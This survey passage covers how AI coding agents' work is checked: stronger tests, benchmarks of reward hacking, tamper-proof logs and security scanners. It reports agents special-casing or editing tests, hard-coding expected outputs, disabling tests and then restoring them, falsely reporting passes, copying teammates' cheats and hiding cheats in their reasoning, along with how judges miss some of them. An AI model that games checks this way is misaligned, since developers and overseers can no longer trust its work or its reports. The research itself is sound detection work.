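Of the 500 tasks, 53 (10.6%) had a flawed new test. The paper calls this a false-negative rate, but Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that it doesn't measure the share of valid patches that the tests reject. The study of 100 rejected patches doesn't supply that share either, because it sorted the patches by kind of error and had no category for correct ones. It is safer to say that 19.8% of the patches failed the stronger tests than that 19.8% were wrong.

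### Testing without a reference patch

PatchDiff, UTBoost and SWE-ABS need a reference patch, which exists for an issue that developers have already resolved but not for a feature that someone has just asked an agent to build. Property-based testing and fuzzing can work without one.

In **property-based testing**, the tester states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs to find one that breaks it. One rule for `shipping` is that a larger order never costs more to ship. If the agent had swapped the two charges, the tool would soon find a pair of orders that breaks the rule. But a function that charges 5 for every order satisfies this rule, so the tester would also need other rules or some ordinary tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues suggest property-based testing as a possible way to do without the reference patch, but leave it to future work.

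**Fuzzing** runs a program on large numbers of random or malformed inputs and checks for crashes. A fuzzer might give `shipping` an empty total, or one with a million digits. It needs no expected answer because a crash is nearly always a fault, but without an expected answer it can't detect that the shop is charging the wrong amount.

Wu, Feng and colleagues describe an older tool, Opad, that judges patches only by crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had already labelled wrong. Those patches came from traditional repair programs, and agents may make different mistakes. Crashes and memory errors are also an imperfect signal, since one valid patch triggered an unrelated fault that was already in the program.

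### Tests that agents write for their own code

Agents can also write the missing tests themselves, and many do without being told. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models from 2025 on SWE-bench Verified. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% of the tasks and created test files in 97.6%, while GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% and created test files in only 2.4%.

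Much of the code in these files prints values instead of testing them. On tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and 5 that check one. Printed values can help the agent understand the program during the task, but they won't alert anyone if a later change breaks the code.

The researchers then changed the instructions. When they told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 359 of the 500 tasks, the same number as before, with 27 newly solved and 27 no longer solved. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write any, it solved 13 fewer tasks and used 49% fewer input tokens. None of the differences in the four models' totals was statistically significant. But the experiment doesn't show that agents can do without testing, because they could still run the project's existing tests, and Kimi's confidence interval includes a loss of as much as 6.4 percentage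 points.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well newer agents' tests tell good patches from bad ones. An agent reads an issue and writes tests for it, and the researchers run the tests on an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's rejected 86% and accepted 67%. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch in 59% of the 619 tasks, but they also classified every other patch correctly in only 9.2% of tasks, the highest share for any agent.

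That last criterion is hard to meet because one mistake in more than a hundred verdicts fails the task, and the researchers had removed the easiest tasks. They also took their labels from the benchmarks' official tests, which are sometimes wrong, although they first screened out tasks whose tests looked weak or too strict. The low acceptance rate matters more in practice, because a developer who merged only the patches that GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted would reject about half of the correct ones.

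*TestSuiteBench* (2026), which uses mutation scores, also finds that agents struggle to write strong tests from a specification.

A further drawback of revising code until it passes such tests is that the gains may not fully carry over to hidden tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues cite an experiment on 449 tasks in which 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed model-written tests, but 50 of those failed the hidden tests. After the model revised its patches using the results, 251 passed the model-written tests, but 64 of those failed the hidden ones. The number passing the model-written tests rose by 22, while the number passing both sets rose by only 8. For GPT-4o, the rises were 22 and 9.

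### Requirements that nobody stated

More tests cannot settle what a program should do when the request doesn't specify it. One issue in matplotlib, a plotting library, reported that saving a figure to a file crashed because the figure's canvas object could not be saved. An agent's patch saved the figure without its canvas, which was still missing when the figure was loaded again. With the reference patch, the canvas was available after loading. The issue doesn't specify whether it should be, so Wang and colleagues left the agent's patch among their 51 undecided cases.

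A generated test would have to require one behaviour, probably the reference patch's. SWE-ABS did this in a Django task about passing a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first. A new test supplied a number as the password, and 25 patches that had passed the original tests failed because they left out the conversion. Yu, Cao and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. But the request, as they summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, and a developer whose passwords are always text would never see the fault.

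## Catching agents that pass the tests without doing the task

An agent that revises its code until the tests pass has not necessarily solved the problem. Suppose the tests for the shop's function `shipping(total)` check orders of 80 and 20 euros. In a simple case of reward hacking, an agent could write code that returns 0 for exactly 80 and 5 for exactly 20. Both tests would pass, but the shop would still have no working way to calculate shipping.

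Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, sorted agents' tricks into four kinds. Agents edited the tests, special-cased the test inputs as in the shipping example, changed how the program compares values, or kept track of earlier calls so that the same input could give different results. GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI models from 2025, used all four, while Claude models of that period mostly edited the tests. An agent can also build each feature to pass its own test, but the features fail when a user combines them. This is harder to recognise because no single line of code looks wrong.

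Hidden tests catch many of these programs, since an agent can't fit its code to a test it has never seen. But a failed hidden test doesn't show whether the agent cheated or made a mistake. Three benchmarks handle this problem in different ways and use different definitions of cheating.

### Tests that contradict the request

Zhong and colleagues created coding tasks that an agent can't pass honestly. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and had a model alter the tests so that they conflict with the written request. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong. For example, one contest problem asks how many numbers in a range meet certain conditions, and an altered test requires 3 when the right answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input. The agent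 can read and edit the tests, but its instructions are to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it finds a faulty one, so every pass counts as cheating.

The team ran the altered repository tests on the reference patch and on the unchanged code, both of which should fail. It discarded 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because one of the two passed. The team did not check the contest problems this way because they lacked standard solutions.

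GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three current Claude models on the contest problems. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), while the stronger Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and the weaker Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All these passes were on one-off tasks, where a single special case is enough to pass.

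How often agents cheat depends heavily on their instructions. On the conflicting contest problems, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% by tightening the instructions, though o3 still cheated on 33% with the strictest wording. On the repository tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting it flag the task for a person and end the run lowered the rate further, to 9%, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. When Ghosh added the sentence "This session is recorded" to Sonnet 5.5's instructions, its cheats on 60 tasks fell from 22 to 6. Adding a plain request not to special-case tests instead reduced them to 1. Its success on the unaltered tasks hardly changed.

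Such warnings don't work everywhere. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its judge models classified the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions, and prompts that stressed valid results did not reliably reduce that rate.

A cheating rate therefore means little without the conditions that produced it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers report whether the agent could inspect the tests, how many independent runs they made, how they decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

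When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still special-case the test inputs.

### Hidden tests, file checks and judge models

An agent that corrects a wrong test has disobeyed its instructions, but some developers would be glad of the correction. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) raise this objection to impossible tasks in *EvilGenie*, and they test agents mostly on problems with an honest solution. They use 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and hold back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Three checks then look for cheating:

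1. The hidden cases flag any program that passes all the visible cases but fails a hidden one.
2. A file check flags any change to the test cases or the testing script.
3. A judge model reads the problem and the program, and classifies the approach.

A person reviews whatever the checks flag. Gabor and colleagues define reward hacking as either hard-coding the answers to test cases or tampering with the testing procedure. They put heuristic solutions in a separate category of undesirable behaviour. Such a program might solve small inputs properly but return a fixed guess for large ones, which could be an agent's best effort at a problem it can't solve. This category also includes deleting the test files after an honest pass, as Google's Gemini did several times.

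On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex with GPT-5 reward-hacked once, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 three times and Gemini once. Claude Code also submitted heuristic solutions to 20.7% of these problems. The other nine problems had wrong test cases or accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers to four of them, Claude Code to three and Gemini to two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference suggests that unfair tests encourage cheating in addition to rejecting correct work.

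A program can fail a hidden test without being a reward hack. In these results, 14 programs across all three agents passed the visible cases but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics, three used an algorithm that was too slow, and one missed an unusual case. All five of the programs from the nine ambiguous problems were hacks, compared with two of the nine programs from problems with sound tests.

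Hidden cases also missed three of Claude Code's heuristic programs, which passed every hidden case because the problems' test cases were poorly chosen. Some hard-coded programs failed even the visible cases, so a method that counts only passes, such as ImpossibleBench's, would overlook those attempts.

The judge models did well here. GPT-5 recognised every known reward hack on the problems with sound tests and raised one false alarm. However, the whole set held only 12 known hacks, and one of the checks had flagged each of them. The researchers only spot-checked the programs that no check had flagged, so a hack that escaped every check could be missing from the figures.

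Impossible tasks test a judge more strictly, because the tester knows which solutions cheat without relying on the judge. Zhong and colleagues' judges caught 86–89% of the cheats on contest problems but only 42–65% on repository tasks. One repository task asked the agent to fix Django's use of outdated names for database settings, but the altered test required the old name to take priority over the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and explained it as backward compatibility. The judge accepted the explanation, although the code did the opposite of what the task asked.

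### The gap between visible and hidden results

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure how far the visible tests overstate the quality of a program. Their 30 tasks ask agents to build whole systems, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests separately check joining two tables and grouping the results, while a hidden test might need both in one query. The measure is

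gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written a separate piece of code for each operation, and the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues call it reward hacking whenever an agent scores higher on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, whether or not it meant to exploit the tests.

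The largest gaps grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (the paper's abstract gives 28). Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared 0.21), so it is a poor guide to the gap on any single task.

The most blatant case came from a task to build a C compiler. Codex stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers there. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run kept the version with the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

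Low gaps also need careful interpretation, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. The real compiler had a gap of only 10 points but failed more than half of the hidden tests. A tester should therefore report the hidden pass rate alongside the gap.

Showing the agent tests that combine features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points as the agent struggled with the additional tests.

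The three benchmarks would classify the same conduct differently.

| What the agent does | ImpossibleBench | EvilGenie | SpecBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-cases the visible tests | A cheat if the altered tests pass | Reward hacking | A gap if hidden tests fail |
| Edits the tests | A cheat if the altered tests pass | Reward hacking | A gap if hidden tests fail |
| Writes a rough method that works on most inputs | A cheat only if it passes the altered tests | Undesirable, but not reward hacking | A gap if hidden tests fail |
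| Builds features that fail in combination | Not tested | Not tested | A gap |

### How much of the gap is honest error

An agent can build a faulty database without trying to fool anyone. Combining features is harder than building them separately, so even a conscientious programmer would make more mistakes on the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues argue that a program that meets the specification would pass both sets of tests, because the hidden ones add no requirements, but this is true only of a perfect program.

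Their own evidence supports the objection. When they sorted the generated programs by cause of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap came from features that did not work together or from unusual cases. They also say the database agent was not deliberately reward hacking. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap reflects lack of skill.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision for another project. Its developers had not used SpecBench's tests, so they could not have fitted the compiler to them. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the failures came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, and the project's own tests had never included such programs. They present this as reward hacking under human guidance, since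 the compiler had met its own tests but missed part of the language. But the result also shows that a gap this large can arise without any attempt to exploit the tests. The median gap for the search-driven agents on this task was 55 points, so ordinary omissions like these might explain a quarter of it.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks and scored the finished work on both the cases the agents could see and hidden ones. On the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, scores averaged 18 points lower on the hidden cases. The researchers also used judge models to look for exploit attempts in all 2,912 runs, checked each finding by hand, and found attempts in 38 runs (1.3%). Even if all 38 had been on those 21 tasks and each had produced a 100-point gap, they would account for less than 2 of the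 18 points.

That calculation depends on a narrow definition of an exploit, in which the agent's commands must show it pursuing the score without doing the intended work. Some agents fell between exploiting the tests and doing the task. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, was supposed to speed up a small version of Python but sped up the practice programs instead. The agents generally seem to have misjudged their work, since they predicted a gap of only 5.5 points when asked. The gap was also smaller where the visible and hidden cases came from the same source (10.6 points) than where they differed by design (23.8 points). SpecBench's visible and hidden tests also differ by design.

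There are reasonable standards besides intent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) points out that an agent can obey every rule and still produce a misleading score, for example by finding a public solution through an ordinary search. A model that remembers a published fix can also produce a misleading score without breaking a rule. The gap is the right measure for a developer deciding whether to release a program, because users will meet the faults whatever caused them. It is a poor measure of whether an agent is willing to cheat. To test that, a tester needs to set impossible tasks or read the code and transcript closely.

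Reading an agent's work does not always show whether it gamed the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists fitting code to visible tests among the reward hacks seen in repository tasks. In one example, an agent working on a date library noticed which settings the tests used and added a branch for them. The paper states only that the patch may fail in other cases, and a developer could reasonably have taken the tests as a guide to the intended behaviour.

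### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

These benchmarks test agents one at a time, but developers increasingly let several agents work on the same code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a contest problem from ImpossibleBench with one faulty test. The instructions forbade special-casing and told the agent to abort and explain if it could not complete the task. Most experiments used only OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

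When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file (34%) cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may act as permission, or that the file may show the agent a method that works. Both probably contribute, because changing only the label changed the cheating rate, and many agents copied rejected cheats.

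Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Testing gpt-5.6-luna alone would have shown a cheating rate of 7%, far below its rate in a team. Vaid concludes that evaluations should let agents see the graded work of others. This doesn't have to involve a large team, since in several experiments he wrote the shared file himself and showed it to one agent at a time. Some of the effect also occurred without a teammate's cheat to look at. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated, and Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests.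 When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

The effect varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test in all of them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they learned to cheat, then showed the resulting code to other models as examples. With code from one of these small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on the number of examples, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. The models and the cheats differ between the two studies, so neither supports a general ranking of developers. Hu and colleagues also found that having an agent review the code reduced the number of cheats delivered, but separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

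Vaid's figures come from short problems that no program could pass without cheating, and in most experiments he planted the first cheat. They don't show how often an agent would start cheating in a real project.

### Checking the agent's account against a record

A tester can ask an agent how it passed, but agents' reports are often wrong even in ordinary work. *EPISTEME* (Ghosh and Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps records that the agent can't edit.

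Ghosh's system, Truthgate, runs the agent in a sealed container while a program outside it signs a log of every tool call. After the agent stops, the system copies the files and reruns the tests on the copy. Ghosh compared two ways of finding cheats from this evidence, using 55 cheats and 202 honest passes from the Claude models. A judge model caught all 55. Fixed rules, which looked for signs such as altered test files or test values copied into the program, caught 27. Each method flagged 5 of the honest passes.

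The judge did just as well when it read only the agent's final report, because the agents admitted the special case in every report on the 55 cheats. They wrote these reports only because Ghosh asked for them after the task and invited the agents to mention anything the user should know. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 cheats. Asking for a final report is therefore an easy and useful check on these models, though they might answer less honestly if the request were worded differently.

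The signed log was more useful for events that left no trace in the finished work. In three runs, Sonnet 5.5 disabled the impossible test and then restored it, so the final files looked untouched. In 5 of 40 runs in a later experiment, it wrote a report saying the tests had passed when it had not yet run them. It corrected all five reports before finishing, and only the log preserved the first versions.

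A log that the agent can edit is much weaker evidence. Ghosh showed this with a scripted agent that sent out a password and then rewrote its transcript. A simple keyword checker reading the transcript missed the leak, but the signed log still showed what had happened. Sonnet 5.5 never altered its transcript in 40 runs, so the likely rate of tampering is below about 9%.

Bobadilla and colleagues record the agent's stated intent as well as its actions. Before running a command, the agent must give a reason and declare the type of action, such as gathering information or making a lasting change. The harness compares the files before and after the command. If the agent declared that it was only gathering information and a file has changed, the declaration was false.

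The researchers tried this on all 206 impossible contest tasks with two models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3. The agents cheated in 49 of the 400 completed runs. In 44 of these (90%), the record revealed the cheating through the agent's own stated reason. One agent wrote that it was replacing a formula with a table of expected values to pass the tests. The comparison with the files found a false declaration in only 3 runs, all among the 44.

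The design partly explains the misses. Agents made most of their edits with a separate file tool, and the harness labels those edits as changes without asking the agent to declare anything, so there is no declaration for the edit to contradict. In three of the five missed runs, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that described the problem but not the edit. In the other two, it also changed the program and gave only a general reason.

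The 90% is not the detection rate a developer could expect in practice, because mechanical checks had already identified the 49 cheating runs before human raters judged whether the stated reasons disclosed the cheat. The study does not measure how often the same reading would flag an honest run. In four of the 49, the test file was too broken to run, so the agent's edit may have been a legitimate repair.

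Truthgate's judge and EPISTEME both relied mainly on agents admitting what they had done, but some models don't. Hu and colleagues trained four small models to pass tests and examined their written reasoning. In two of the models, nearly all the reasoning that accompanied a cheat either omitted the cheat or presented it as legitimate, although nobody had trained them to conceal anything.

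## Scanning agent-written code for security flaws without running it

An agent can pass every test without cheating and still write insecure code. For example, its document importer might write files outside the intended folder when given a maliciously crafted archive. Static analysis tools, or scanners, search the text of the code for such flaws. They are usually the first security check because they don't require running the program or specifying its correct output.

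### Matching patterns and following data

The simplest rules match code that is often dangerous. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* describes conventional static analysis as this kind of pattern matching. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, flags calls to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. Such a rule can raise an alarm even when the text passed to `eval` is harmless. Semgrep, which covers many languages, lets users write rules as code templates with gaps.

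More elaborate rules also take account of where the data came from. This is called data-flow analysis or taint tracking, and in the importer it would work as follows:

1. The rule lists the file names inside an archive as a source of untrusted data, because whoever made the archive chose them.
2. The scanner marks every value that the code derives from such a name, including the full path that the importer builds from it.
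3. The rule lists the command that writes a file as a place where untrusted data can do harm. If a marked value reaches that command without passing a check that the scanner recognises, the scanner raises an alarm.

CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, has many rules of this type. They miss a flaw if the scanner cannot trace the data, for instance through a library it has no information about.

Scanners usually label their findings with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list kept by the American nonprofit MITRE. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) describes the list as a standard classification of weaknesses that can become vulnerabilities. The importer's path traversal is CWE-22, and a missing permission check is CWE-862. Testers can use the shared numbers to compare tools that use different rules.

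Scanning is also fast. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) scanned 1,355 Python files with two tools in 77 seconds. They also had a model look for further flaws in the files that passed and then attack them, which took nearly 29 hours.

Researchers often rely on a scanner to judge whether code is secure. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reviewed nine papers on secure code generation from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight evaluated the code with static analysis tools, and four of those eight included no manual inspection. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusted models' internal parameters to make their code safer, and measured success by the share of programs that CodeQL classified as secure. By that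 measure, a model that switched from flaws CodeQL detects to flaws it misses would appear to have improved.

### Exploitable code that two scanners passed

Pourleyli and colleagues measured how often code that passes a scan can still be attacked. They used 121 samples from SecurityEval, a set of programming tasks built around particular weaknesses; 810 adversarial scenarios from the RedCode benchmark; and 424 samples from CyberNative, a collection of vulnerable code written by models. Bandit or Semgrep flagged 701 of the samples, and the other 654 passed both.

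A small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-nano, then examined each of the 654 files five times and reported any weakness it found in at least three runs. It reported 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 files. The same model, with different instructions, wrote attacks and ran them in a sealed container. It confirmed 120 of the weaknesses and partly confirmed another 20.

| Result | Files | Share of the 654 clean files |
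|---|---|---|
| At least one weakness confirmed | 83 | 12.7% |
| At least one confirmed or partly confirmed | 95 | 14.5% |

The samples came from datasets assembled to study insecure code or risky behaviour, so these rates don't apply to the everyday work of coding agents. RedCode supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses. In SecurityEval, which is closest to ordinary programming requests, the model confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses.

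The true rate for the datasets themselves could be higher or lower. It could be higher because the model attacked only the 235 files in which it suspected a flaw, so flaws in the other 419 would not appear in the results. The container also had no network access, which rules out some attacks. The rate could be lower because no person checked the verdicts, and a model may confirm its own suspicions too easily. This model confirmed all 29 of its suspicions about predictable random numbers. Pourleyli and colleagues point out that verifying this weakness often amounts to showing that the code uses an ordinary random number generator instead of a secure one, which the model had already identified when it raised the suspicion.

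The 120 confirmed weaknesses also varied in severity. Of these, 56 involved predictable random numbers or excessive use of memory or computing time, which are among the easiest weaknesses to demonstrate and often do less damage than flaws such as letting an attacker run commands. The model also confirmed seven cases of path traversal, the importer's flaw. Bandit missed these even though it had flagged path traversal in other files, so a scanner can miss instances of a weakness it has a rule for.

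### Misses and false alarms against human labels

Pourleyli and colleagues attacked only files that had passed the scan, so they couldn't measure how many of the scanners' alarms were false. Firouzi and Ghafari measured both false alarms and missed flaws. They used 1,080 Python samples that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, each designed to invite one specific weakness. A trained reviewer checked every sample for that weakness, and a second reviewer independently labelled one sample per task, with very high agreement. They found the weakness in 39% of the samples.

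CodeQL flagged 34% of the flawed samples, and 67% of its alarms were correct. Semgrep flagged 54% of them, but only 52% of its alarms were correct. The approximate counts below are calculated from these rates and the rates for samples that both tools flagged.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Flaws caught (of 421) | Flaws missed | Sound samples flagged (of 659) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL flags it | 143 | 278 | 71 |
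| Semgrep flags it | 227 | 194 | 210 |
| Both flag it | 126 | 295 | 40 |
| Either flags it | 244 | 177 | 241 |

Running both Semgrep and CodeQL and acting on every alarm would still miss about 42% of the flaws, and half the alarms would be false. Adding CodeQL to Semgrep catches only about 17 more flaws because the two tools mostly find the same ones.

Semgrep's misses and false alarms roughly cancelled out, so it classified 60% of the samples as secure, close to the human figure of 61%. A study could therefore have used Semgrep to estimate how often GPT-4o writes insecure code, but a developer who used it to decide which files to repair would have missed some insecure files and picked some secure ones.

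False alarms are a bigger problem when flaws are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patches contain a flaw and Semgrep's error rates match those in this study. It would catch 27 of the flawed patches and flag about 300 sound ones, so a developer would investigate about eleven false alarms for every real flaw it caught. The ratio is probably better in an ordinary project, where much of the code has nothing to do with these weaknesses and is less likely to trigger the rules. Still, developers who keep finding nothing wrong may stop investigating.

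In one sample, both scanners missed a faulty protection. The program was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on its own site. It checked the address against a text pattern but never examined the host name, which determines the site the browser visits, so a disguised address could pass. GPT-4o often offered this code as secure.

The study covers one older model and one language, and checks each sample only for the weakness its task was designed to invite. The scanners also flagged other weaknesses, but nobody checked whether those reports were correct.

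### Flaws proved by a solver

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports a much higher miss rate. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, and their COBALT tool uses a solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of mathematical conditions. Many of the flaws they look for involve integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it.

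For example, a C program may need memory for n whole numbers of four bytes each, and so calculates 4n. If the result has only 32 bits, anything from 2³² upwards wraps around and starts again from zero. The solver looks for a value of n that satisfies

4n mod 2³² < n.

One such value is n = 2³⁰ + 1. Then 4n = 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program reserves space for one number and then starts storing more than a billion, overwriting whatever comes after that space in memory.

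Blain and Noiseux compared COBALT with six other tools on 250 programs written by five models. COBALT's solver proved a flaw in 90 of them. Semgrep, Bandit, CodeQL and three scanners for C together flagged only 2 of those 90. Both detections were coincidental, because Semgrep had flagged an unsafe text function in the same code rather than the overflow.

But a flaw proved in this way isn't necessarily exploitable. The solver shows that some value of n causes an overflow, though an attacker also needs a way to supply that value. COBALT's published example puts no constraints on n. In a finished program, n might be a fixed number, or another function might already reject large values. The example also assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On an ordinary 64-bit computer, C calculates this product with 64 bits, so a positive 32-bit n is too small to make it wrap around.

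According to Blain and Noiseux, CodeQL's overflow rules look for a path from untrusted input to the calculation, or for a known unsafe pattern. A short function that receives n from unseen code contains no such path, so it may be reasonable for CodeQL not to flag it. The scanners' 88 misses therefore include both flaws they should have caught and flaws that would matter only in certain programs, and the study does not separate the two.

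Blain and Noiseux tested seven selected findings on running code, and six of the attacks worked. Four caused memory errors, one exposed a weakly protected password and one extracted records from a test database. Blain and Noiseux wrote the surrounding test programs and supplied the harmful values, so these trials show that the faults occur when the code receives such a value, but not that an attacker could deliver one. The seventh finding was an archive flaw like the importer's, where the vulnerable code was present but Python 3.12 blocked the attack.

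### Protections that are missing or not connected

Scanners can miss flaws caused by missing code, including some of the worst ones, because their rules mostly describe code that is present. Suppose the importer has a web page for deleting earlier imports that is meant for administrators, but any visitor can use it. The code may contain nothing suspicious, and only the developer knows who the page was meant for. A project can write its own rule that every page must check the user's permission, but someone has to list the exceptions, and the rule won't catch a page that checks for the wrong permission.

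In Pourleyli and colleagues' results, neither Bandit nor Semgrep reported a missing permission check or an unlimited use of resources (CWE-770) in any of the 1,355 files. The model confirmed six cases of each in the files that had passed.

Coding agents often leave out such protections, according to a study by DryRun Security, which sells security reviews of code. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes how DryRun had Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini each build a tracker for children's allergies and an online racing game. The instructions didn't mention security. DryRun's own review agent found at least one flaw in 26 of the agents' 30 pull requests (87%).

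All three agents left sensitive operations open to users who had not logged in. In the game, their code also accepted scores and balances from the player's computer without checking them on the server. This flaw would be hard to catch with an ordinary pattern rule, because receiving a score is normal in a game.

The agents wrote some protections but did not apply them everywhere they were needed. Every codebase contained code for rate limiting, which blocks someone who sends too many requests, such as repeated guesses at a password, but no agent had connected it to the application. The agents also wrote a correct login check for ordinary web requests but did not use it for the game's WebSocket connections, which stay open so that the server and the player can keep exchanging messages. A search for rate limiting or login checks would have found both and made the application look protected.

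The 87% comes from a model-based reviewer that DryRun sells, and the article reports neither a human check of the reviewer's findings nor a false-alarm rate. The total of 143 issues is also hard to interpret, because the final scans of the six finished applications list only 53. Agents may have fixed some issues before the final scans, and the scans of successive pull requests may have counted others more than once. The specific examples are stronger evidence than the percentage, because a flaw in how parts of the program connect is easy to verify. A developer can check, for example, whether the application ever calls the rate limiter.

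### Veracode's rates by type of flaw

Veracode, which sells scanners, regularly tests how often models write secure code without being asked to make it secure. According to Security Today, it graded the code for the 2025 edition with its own scanner, Veracode Static Analysis. It used its scanner again for the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), and presumably for the October edition too. If so, a pass means the scanner did not find the flaw it was looking for.

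In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average pass rate of 62% and called it the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. The press release gives the previous high as 68%, but Veracode had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, which would make the gain in the top score only one percentage point.

Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, sets out the results by type of flaw.

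| Type of flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection (user input changes a database command) | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting (user input runs as code in a web page) | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection (user input forges entries in a log) | 12% | 12.6% |

Avoiding cross-site scripting often only requires choosing a safe function for displaying text, which a model can learn from recent code. To prevent log injection, the model has to trace user input through the program to where it is logged. Vonk attributes the difference in progress on the two flaws to this. But when a scanner grades the code, a low pass rate can also include secure code whose protection the scanner did not recognise.

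Vonk could not reconcile these figures with the headline. The four October rates average 50.4%, not 62%. Veracode may have given some types of flaw more weight, but fixed weights cannot make an average rise by more than its fastest-rising part. The average reportedly rose by six points since July, while no row in the table rose by more than about three. Vonk suggests that newer models, added when the list grew from 11 to 18, explain part of the jump. But their better scores should have raised the rows too, so a change in the mix of tasks or the method of calculation seems more likely. The rates for each type of flaw are a safer guide than the average, and they have changed little since July.

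### Packages from outside the project

Agents also add packages, which are code that other people have published. Scanning the agent's own patch may miss a flaw inside a package, so developers use a separate check called software composition analysis. It lists the packages and versions a program uses and compares them with databases of known vulnerabilities. It can't find a flaw that nobody has reported, and it may flag a faulty function that the program never calls.

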